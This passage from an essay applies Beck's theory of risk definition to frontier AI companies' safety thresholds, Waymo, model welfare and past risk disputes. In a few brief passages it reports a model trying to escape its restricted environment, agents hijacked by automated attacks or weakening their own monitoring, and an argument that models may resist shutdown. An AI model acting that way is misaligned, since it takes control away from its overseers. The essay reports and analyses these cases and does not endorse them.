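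A manufacturer can still influence which failures a numerical limit covers. Boeing classified a malfunction in the flight-control software of its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply to it. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

AI developers mostly describe their limits in words. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. These thresholds are defined by ability and only imply the acceptable level of risk. A model is acceptable with ordinary safeguards below the threshold and with stronger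 ones above it.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at "an acceptable level". A regulator could not divide that level among 20 developers, as the aviation authorities did with their accident rate. Twenty models that each fell just short of replacing a rare expert would all pass.

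### Who may move the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all write their own risk thresholds and can change them. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026), and its public log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Another version took effect in July.

The May version changed the higher biology threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it looks like a higher bar, since a model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic published a marked-up copy, so outsiders could see the change,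 but it did not need anyone's consent to make it.

| | Framework | Who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold | How a competitor's conduct can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The company, with outside review of some reports | It promises to delay development only if it has a significant lead, and will not promise to follow its stricter, industry-wide recommendations alone |
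| OpenAI | April 2025 | The company's leadership, advised by senior staff | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similar model |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The company's own governance bodies | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The company can reach a judgement under it very quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company reached its provisional judgement on Astra the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days. This speed is useful when a model is dangerous, but it leaves outsiders no time to disagree.

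The clauses about competitors in AI developers' safety policies assume that a developer adds little risk by doing what a rival has already done. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI attached conditions, including publicly admitting that it had made the change. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy likewise allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a capability threshold without comparable ones, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small. This reasoning is correct for any one company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the acceptable level of risk for all of them.

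Anthropic's promise to pause has weakened as well. The first version of its policy committed the company to stop developing and releasing models if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, commits the company to a delay only if it has a significant lead over its rivals and the risk of catastrophe is significant. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

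Outsiders have gained some power. Since the end of April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Reviewers' findings can embarrass the company, but reviewers can't overrule its decisions.

### A threshold at 1.97

One of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical. The company crosses it if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve, so that they gain in one year what would otherwise take two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out two further conditions. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

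In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in an unredacted version of the company's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

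At a factor of 1.97, small choices about the baseline can determine whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. Suppose models improve by 19.7 points a year on some scale. If they would have improved by 10 points without AI's help, the factor is 1.97, which is below the threshold, but if they would have improved by 9.8, it is 2.01, which is above. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, because it is the progress Anthropic would have made if it had not used AI in its research.

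On 9 November, Anthropic then stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told prospective shareholders in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one statement concerned a single model and the other the company's overall progress. The policy also allows a judgement based on expectation, which is sensible because the research behind a trend is over by the time the trend is visible. Four days before the filing, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

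Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing methods for faster research would make the problem worse, but the public has to take the result on trust. The investigation was still unusual in an industry where most information about the risks comes from the companies, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) observes.

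### Anthropic's judgements on biology

Anthropic judged several models against its biology thresholds in the autumn of 2026. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached the lower threshold. Anthropic (2026) calls this a conservative assumption, and its summary for Mythos 5.1 admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model has passed that threshold. Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

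For the higher threshold, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who tried to use Opus 5.5 for advanced work. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise missed. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts and was below the threshold. Anthropic still restricted the model's help with biology research that could be used for both good and harm.

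Mythos 5.2 was released in November with the same verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on hard scientific problems, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus exercise, 13 of the 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were.

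Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents closely, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what sort of number would have. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled in two months and the verdict had not changed, which may well be right if feasibility is what matters. Anthropic could have announced beforehand that a score of 6, for example, would count as crossing. A figure chosen in advance can be wrong, but it is harder to adjust once the results are in. Anthropic has done something similar for AI research. It expects a model able to replace its research staff to score 85 per cent on a test built from its engineers' real problems, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent.

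Setting safeguards also means deciding how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong restrictions on biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. In August, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had cut the number of biology requests that an earlier Fable model blocked by about 85 per cent, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. The change probably helped many students and doctors but may have slightly increased the risk of an engineered disease, and Anthropic made that decision for everyone who might catch one.

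### What the European code asks for

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must write down criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The criteria should normally include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead with development or release.

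The code therefore requires every signatory to set a limit but lets each choose its own. Two companies could adopt quite different tiers for help with a biological weapon and both comply. The European Commission can question a weak choice, and it has had the power to fine providers of these models since August 2026. But without a common figure, its officials would have to argue that a company's limit was unreasonable, probably against that company's own experts.

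OpenAI responded to the code and to California's law with a single document, which uses "systemic" risk for both the European category and California's "catastrophic" risk. The combined process covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might evade human oversight. Using one set of tests for both laws is efficient, but it gives a company some reason to concentrate on the harms that both name.

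Safeguards also need an acceptable failure rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without that, a company can meet its own requirement even with a weak filter. The code's safety margin addresses this problem, but the code does not specify how wide the margin must be.

### Have developers replaced safety engineering?

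Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, accuse AI developers and safety organisations of "safety revisionism". In traditional safety engineering, society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers must then show that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers kept terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changed their meaning and set the limits themselves. A developer can now argue that its system is safe enough without referring to any level of risk the public has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West are most concerned about military AI, where they think talk of human extinction and an arms race with China has helped to justify lower standards.

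They use Starr as a contrast. He worked on the atomic bomb and approved of its use against Japan, yet he held that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. He also warned that risks of the same total size can differ in ways that matter to people. Disabling one person for a year may be worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, but a calculation of total days would not show this difference.

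Nuclear power's history is less flattering than they suggest. Until 1975 a single American agency both promoted and regulated the industry, and its successor adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986, long after utilities had ordered most of the country's reactors. AI safety researchers also don't all want faster adoption, and many have campaigned for a pause. But the main criticism fits the companies' frameworks well. The people who measure a frontier model's risk work for the people who decide whether to accept it, and no elected body has set the acceptable level.

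Developers reasonably reply that nobody has the failure statistics that a numerical limit requires. An aircraft engineer can look up how often a valve fails, but a language model has no such parts, companies replace it every few months, and its behaviour depends on what people ask. Testing alone cannot supply these statistics, because showing that a system meets a limit of one in a billion would take billions of tasks without a failure. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the system. He accepts that the risk will never be zero and proposes that the law require risk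 assessments and outside testing.

A developer that can't measure its model's risk has good reason not to claim that the model meets a one-in-a-billion limit, but that doesn't justify letting the developer choose the limit. A legislature can decide how much risk to tolerate before anyone can measure it. Nuclear engineers had no statistics on meltdowns either, so a 1975 government study estimated the chance of one by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, partly because the study had understated its own uncertainty. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Although the study's numbers were unreliable, critics could challenge them line by line.

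AI developers now have plenty of statistics on less drastic failures. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker hijacked Claude Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts while the model was operating a computer. At that rate, about 700 in a million attempts would succeed. When testers tempted Opus 5.5 to break out of its restricted environment, it tried in 1.5 per cent of cases, though none of the attempts was serious. No public authority has decided whether either figure is low enough.

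### Waymo and the closed freeway

Driverless cars have a much longer record, and people still disagree about whether they are safe enough. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported that November. On 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo replied that there had been no collisions or injuries.

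Neither side had to dispute the other's facts, because they were using different measures.

| Measure | Waymo's record |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes per mile | 82% fewer than comparable human drivers |
| Deaths per mile | Too few miles for a firm comparison |
| Obeying closures and police | Several failures in one incident |

If the acceptable level is the injury rate of human drivers, Waymo meets it easily. At an assumed rate of four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had 1,080 over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, and Waymo would have had about 194. The freeway incident doesn't add to Waymo's count, and the miles the cars drove on the way to the closure slightly improve its rate.

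The result for deaths is much less certain. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect about three over the distance Waymo analysed, and chance could easily add or remove one or two. The injury figure is also an average over all kinds of road. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its miles were probably on slower streets. Beck's complaint about the two apples applies here, because a good average can hide a bad record on one type of road.

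California judged the cars by what they did, whether or not anyone was hurt. The police would stop a human driver who tried to pass a roadblock, and a clean accident record would be no defence. The state had good reason to treat the cars the same way, since there may be workers on foot behind a closure, and waiting for injuries would mean waiting until a worker was hit. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a limit for AI in safety-critical uses, arguing that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. The incident partly supports them. One careless driver might enter a closure, but several Waymo cars did so, and cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake.

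The measure based on conduct also has a drawback. Some passengers who could no longer take a driverless car on the freeway would have ridden with a human driver instead. If Waymo also has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on freeways, the ban would lead to more injuries, but the overall average doesn't show how the two compare there. After the order, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but it continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

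Carscoops reported that by 30 November the company had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix. American recall law uses yet another measure, requiring a manufacturer to recall a vehicle if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if it has never caused a crash.

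## Whether building a technology gives power to define its dangers

Waymo had most of the data about its cars, yet California decided which failures would take them off the freeway. Beck's comparison with Marx suggests this should be unusual, because the people who create a danger normally have more power than others to define it.

### What the comparison with Marx requires

In Marx's account, a weaver without a loom had to work for someone who owned one, and the owner kept part of what the weaver produced. If the power to define risks works the same way, an identifiable group must control the means of defining them, such as laboratories, records and official procedures. The group must also gain from that control and be able to shift danger onto others.

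Beck was clearest about how producers shift dangers onto others. He argued that they export dangers to countries whose elites see an opportunity in them, or leave them to future generations. He had more trouble identifying the group responsible than Marx, who could point to the mill owner. In his 2009 article, Beck called global threats a "coproduction" of science, business and politics.

Mythen's 2004 book on Beck calls relations of definition a "notoriously slippery" term. Beck used it for government, science, law, the media and business together, and often wrote as if they acted as one block. Mythen replies that these institutions consist of people who disagree and who also belong to the public. The institutions differ from country to country too. These points considerably weaken the idea of a ruling class of risk definers, but they weaken Beck's own wording less, because it mentions rules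 and capacities as well as institutions. A rule about proof can favour chemical companies even if the judges who apply it have no connection with the industry.

One of Mythen's examples shows that a technology's owner can lose a dispute over its risks even when the owner's estimate is much more accurate. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil platform, at sea. Greenpeace estimated that it held 5,000 tonnes of oil, while Shell's figure was around 50. Activists occupied the platform and called for a boycott, and Shell gave up the plan. An independent Norwegian inspection put the amount at 75 to 100 tonnes, and Greenpeace apologised.

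### Is this only economic power?

Several critics doubt that Beck discovered a new kind of power. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, argues that wealthy people can usually buy their way out of danger. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, many of the poorest residents had no transport out of the city. Mythen draws on the British social theorist David Goldblatt, who held that dangers seldom return to the people who produce them. Beck cited Goldblatt when he described relations of definition as relations of domination. But Goldblatt's point makes this domination look fairly familiar, because people who can move away from a danger have less need to control how others define it.

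The sociologist Brent Marshall (1999) explains where pollution ends up without referring to definitions. Companies build dirty factories where labour is cheap and officials enforce the rules loosely. This can happen even if everyone involved knows exactly what the factories emit. He cites research that found higher toxic emissions in Indiana's rural counties than in its cities, and he describes how indebted countries accepted polluting industries because they needed the export earnings. Michael Rustin's review *Incomplete Modernity* adds that Beck hardly mentions the right to property, on which the whole system rests.

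One way to separate economic power from the power to define risks is to ask whether a harm would still fall on the same people if everyone agreed about it. In 2021 and 2022, according to Time magazine, workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter. Reading distressing text was the job, and ordinary economic power, in the form of low wages and a shortage of other work, explains who did it. By contrast, the problem for a job applicant rejected by a biased program lies largely in the rules on evidence, because she may not know that a program ranked her, and she might win in court if she had the rejection rates.

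Beck's best defence is that the rules for defining a danger can change while ownership stays the same. When Congress required approval for new medicines in 1962, drug companies kept their factories, patents and laboratories, but they lost the right to start selling a drug if officials missed the deadline to object. The power to define a danger is therefore partly separate from wealth, though wealth still helps, since a rich company can pay for lobbyists, lawyers and studies.

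Curran (2018), in *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis*, tries to keep both ideas with the term "risk-class". On this view, class affects who can avoid the worst risks, so a growing number of risks can deepen class inequality. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2017), an earlier book by Curran used the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Banks had paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, so the sellers of a risk were also paying for its official definition. Many securities with the highest rating then failed. This example fits the comparison with Marx better than most of Beck's examples, because it is fairly easy to identify the group, what it gained and who bore the losses.

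### What AI companies control

In *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner et al., 2011), a set of responses to a meeting with Beck, the literary scholar Cheryl Lousley urged researchers to expose those who "own the means of manufacturing global risk". Those who own the means of making a risk don't necessarily own the means of defining it. A chemical company owns its factory, for example, but anyone downstream can send a sample of river water to a laboratory.

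With frontier AI, the same companies come close to owning both. Outsiders need to test a system that the company owns and runs on its own computers. They can prompt a released model, but they need the developer's permission to see its training data, the logs of what its agents did, or a model still in development. The developer also decides how much of an outside review the public may read, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence about its research.

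Companies employ much of the expertise as well. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this in the journal *Science* in 2023.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

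Employment can also limit what experts say. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

This control has limits. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine how it works, and the best of these are only some months behind the leading closed models. A developer's monopoly on evidence about a particular level of ability is therefore short, though a lot can go wrong in those months. Governments can also demand access, and legislatures pass the statutes that define a company's duties. AI developers resemble Marx's owners of the means of production more than Shell did, but while a mill owner didn't have to share ownership of his looms, AI developers share the power to define risk with legislators and courts.

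### Who sets the research agenda?

Strauss and colleagues' *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares what companies and universities study. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. OpenAI's o3-mini model helped them identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about one in eight, which they sorted into eight subjects. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation.

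They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. They also found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright. University researchers cannot easily fill these gaps, because the companies own the records of how people use the models.

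The pattern is consistent with corporate influence but doesn't prove it. A company has a good reason to study a model while it can still change it, and alignment is a hard problem that many university researchers would work on anyway. The sample also left out most of the world's universities. The study used a model from one of the companies it examined to sort the papers, which is slightly awkward but probably made little difference to the result.

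Research on tobacco provides an example of stronger evidence. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Of the other 75, 10 (13 per cent) reached that conclusion. Both groups were reviewing much the same research, so differences in subject cannot easily explain the gap. A similar study for AI would compare what researchers with and without company funding conclude about one danger, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon.

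Companies can also influence a definition when other people adopt their ideas. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), traces the European threshold of 10^25 training operations to the "scaling laws", which OpenAI researchers published in January 2020. They found that a language model's errors fall predictably as developers add data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and computing power. In their formula for computing power, the error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11 per cent.

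The error in this formula measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Anyone who uses it to judge danger has to assume that better prediction brings more general ability, and that more ability brings more risk. Boine argues that many AI safety researchers shared the first assumption with the companies they were watching. When ChatGPT appeared, European negotiators had little time and almost no evidence about the harms of general-purpose models, so they turned to the people who had followed these companies most closely.

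The threshold misses some dangers that have little to do with a model's size. Boine's example is Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends and romantic partners. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after becoming attached to one of them. Character.AI's models probably took far fewer than 10^25 operations to train, and the Act does not list companionship as a high-risk use.

This is an unusual kind of corporate power, though. OpenAI's researchers supplied the theory, but the people who turned it into a legal threshold wanted to restrain companies such as OpenAI, and the resulting duties fall on the largest developers. A company influencing the law for its own benefit would presumably have got rules that suited it better.

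### Companies that warn about their own products

Beck expected institutions that produce dangers to play them down. According to Mythen's book, he listed denial, misinformation and mystification among their methods. In 1990, for example, the British minister John Gummer fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras to show that British beef was safe. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done nearly the opposite. All three signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies have kept publishing warnings since.

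Mythen's 2005 article describes powerful people who gained from making a danger look larger, which suggests one way to amend Beck's theory. Before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush warned that the final proof of the threat might be a mushroom cloud. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons. If the power to define a risk includes the power to exaggerate it, a producer may gain as much from warning of a danger as from denying it.

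People have offered four main explanations for the AI companies' warnings. They overlap, but each predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The same fears in private, or before the company had anything to sell |
| Publicity | Warnings that dwell on impressive abilities and leave out embarrassing faults |
| Shaping regulation | Support for rules that hurt rivals more, and opposition to rules that bind the company |
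| A claim to be the indispensable expert | Warnings that come with a case for letting the company go on building |

There is good evidence that the founders, at least, sincerely believed AI was dangerous. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011, three years before Google bought the company, that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May of that year he told Elon Musk, in a private email not written for customers or legislators, that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be better if somebody other than Google got there first. The email became public through a lawsuit in 2024.

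Some employees were also willing to lose money for their views. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. His later warnings can hardly have been advertising for OpenAI. But even if a founder was sincere in 2015, or someone who has resigned is sincere, that doesn't establish why a company with thousands of employees issues a particular warning now.

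Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of all-powerful AI inflates the value of ordinary products. Boine answers that OpenAI began with the mission of building artificial general intelligence, a system as competent as people at all tasks, and that most of its early staff believed in it. Both can be right. When OpenAI warns that a model can find weaknesses in well-defended computers, a security company may read the warning as a reason to buy it. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI was speeding up its research, an effect its own safety policy treats as a danger. But publicity is a poor explanation for other disclosures, because reports of agents that forge identities or weaken their own monitoring make a product less attractive to most customers.

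The companies have both supported and resisted regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill. Anthropic supported a later California bill, SB 53, in 2025, then circulated a federal draft that gave officials little power to block a model. Companies have generally preferred rules about distant catastrophes to rules that could stop their next release. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers, which does not fit well with the popular theory that the companies want regulation to crush small competitors.

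Altman's email also supports the fourth explanation. In a few lines, he moved from fearing that nobody could stop AI to thinking he should help build it. Anthropic openly makes a similar argument, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. People can believe this sincerely even though it is very convenient for them. The fourth explanation matters most for Beck's theory because, if only the builders of a dangerous technology understand it well enough to control it, everyone who fears it has to rely on them.

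Internal documents would be the best way to tell these explanations apart. American lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release papers showing that executives had privately accepted dangers they denied in public. The equivalent evidence at AI companies would be executives privately doubting the dangers they announce. The few emails released so far suggest that the fear was real. Decisions that hurt a company's business are also informative, but that record is less favorable to the companies. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September 2026, but Anthropic has weakened its own promise to pause.

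Beck's expectation still holds in a narrower form. AI companies warn loudly about catastrophes that have not happened, for which nobody can yet sue them, but they are usually more guarded about present harms that could cost them money. OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach described a vulnerability in the government's server, and several developers have spent years in court denying that they infringed copyright.

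### Anthropic and Microsoft on model welfare

AI companies also disagree about which dangers are real. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, starting on 12 November. Business Standard reported that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether anyone could wrong them. In 2025, it had already let some models end abusive conversations.

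Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December 2026, TechSpot reported that he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He argued that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them during training that their welfare matters.

The two companies therefore disagree about who is in danger. Anthropic is taking a precaution against possible harm to the model, while Suleyman thinks part of that precaution harms people. They also disagree about how much harm an unnecessary precaution would do. A ban on gratuitous cruelty barely restricts Anthropic's customers, so even a small chance that a model can suffer might justify it. Suleyman argues that the harm could be enormous, because a model that values its own welfare may resist being switched off.

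His argument is stronger against training than against banning abusive users. Anthropic can suspend an abusive user without teaching the model anything about its own interests, so the ban itself seems fairly safe. To test his claim about training, researchers could train two copies of a model, one of them on documents about the importance of its welfare, and compare how often each resists shutdown.

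A test for suffering is much harder to design. People usually learn about another person's pain from what that person says and does, but a developer can train a model to say that it suffers or that it feels nothing. The developer therefore has even more control over this evidence than over the logs of an agent's behaviour. Anthropic could make its models sound more as if they suffer, and Microsoft could make its own sound less so, without either company learning whether the models suffer.

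Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the dispute. Microsoft sells AI to businesses that would not want to have duties towards their software, and Anthropic may benefit if customers think its models are remarkable enough to have feelings. But Microsoft also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to five billion dollars in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in the company whose policy Suleyman calls dangerous.

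The factory owners Marx described competed with one another and still had power over their workers. Similarly, the dispute between AI companies rules out a single corporate definition of AI risk but leaves the companies with a great deal of authority. Anthropic's ban took effect through its own terms of use, and Microsoft can train its models on the opposite view without asking anyone. Legislators can intervene. In 2024 Utah barred state bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, which settles a point of law there but doesn't restrict what a developer teaches a model about itself.

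## How publics, journalists and outside experts contest a definition

People who neither build a technology nor write its rules can still change what counts as a danger, though this often takes a long time. In April 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the local river. Residents complained that the water was brown, smelled bad and gave them rashes, but officials told them it was safe. When lead test results came in during 2015, state officials left out two high samples, which lowered the calculated level from 18 parts per billion to 11, below the federal action level of 15.

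Residents then worked with engineers from Virginia Tech to test hundreds of taps. A local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, used hospital records to show that the share of young children with high blood lead levels had roughly doubled. State officials disputed her figures at first, but Flint stopped using the river within a month of her announcement in September 2015. The residents had been right about the water for more than a year, but they needed measurements from outside experts to get the state to act.

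### Why challengers argue like scientists

The German sociologist Christoph Lau, who sometimes wrote with Beck, thought this was typical. In *Social Conflicts about the Definition of Risks*, Lau (1992) argued that how people define a risk affects who counts as threatened, who is to blame, what prevention will cost, and even which scientists are competent to study it. The parties seldom fight openly over these things and instead argue about causes and probabilities. In a German version of the argument, *Neue Risiken und gesellschaftliche Konflikte* ("new risks and social conflicts"), Lau (1991) contrasted this with older disputes over wages, in which workers could strike and count what they had won. In a dispute over risk, the main resources are information, research findings and arguments, and even people with moral objections have to use them. Lau's example was biotechnology, which is hard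 to condemn as "deviltry" without explaining what harm it will do.

Arguing this way has drawbacks. Everyday knowledge loses its value, as the Flint residents' complaints about smell and rashes did. Groups are also held to the arguments they make, so one that relies on a measurement can lose when somebody produces a better one. Greenpeace had to apologise for its estimate of the oil on the Brent Spar. When experts contradict each other in public, people trust science less, although they depend on it more than before.

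In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, challenged COMPAS, a program used in criminal courts to score defendants' risk of reoffending. They obtained the records of more than 7,000 people who had been arrested in Broward County, Florida, and scored by the program. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of the white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

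Both could be right. Suppose the police rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A program labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second "high risk", and 60 per cent of those labelled in each group are rearrested, so the label is equally reliable for both. But it wrongly marks 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested (40 per cent), compared with 8 of 80 in the second (10 per cent). Mathematicians soon proved that an imperfect program cannot equalise every such measure when the groups' rearrest rates differ. ProPublica's figures started a field of research on fairness. They also moved the argument towards error rates and away from whether courts should use such scores at all, a question that error rates cannot settle.

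Lau also described three ways of making a risk seem more acceptable, each with a counterpart in AI. The first is to present a technological danger as natural, for example by comparing a reactor's radiation with natural background radiation. People do something similar when they talk of powerful AI as bound to arrive, as if nobody were deciding to build it. The second is to present the danger as a sacrifice the community must make. West Germans heard that a country with few raw materials needed nuclear power, and Americans now hear that they must beat China at AI. The third is to make individuals responsible, as when a company tells users to check a chatbot's answers. These arguments may be correct, but they all take some pressure off the people who make the decisions.

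### Accidents, reporters and courts

Beck claims that each catastrophe makes the power to define risks more visible, and the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl accident fits this claim. West Germany's radiation protection commission recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse set its limit at 20. Milk with 100 becquerels per litre was therefore fit to drink under the commission's limit but not under Hesse's, and anyone who read a newspaper could see that somebody had chosen these numbers.

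Beck's claim that accidents make definitional power visible depends on newspapers. He made the media central to his theory, as the place where people define risks, dispute them and criticise those responsible. But in 1998 the British media scholar Simon Cottle criticised his remarks on the media as thin and sometimes contradictory, and complained that he had neglected research on how journalists choose their stories and sources. Reporters on a deadline tend to call officials and large organisations, which are easy to reach and seem authoritative. A sudden accident also makes a better story than a slow poisoning. Cottle's criticism seems right, and it limits Beck's claim. An accident makes definitional power visible only if somebody obtains the documents and an editor prints them, as the Medicare breach showed in 2026.

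Publicity works faster when the harm has an identifiable victim. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself, and she quoted his conversations in her complaint. A year later California adopted a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. Legislators had acted on a plausible account and a transcript, which is weaker evidence than one would expect from Lau's theory.

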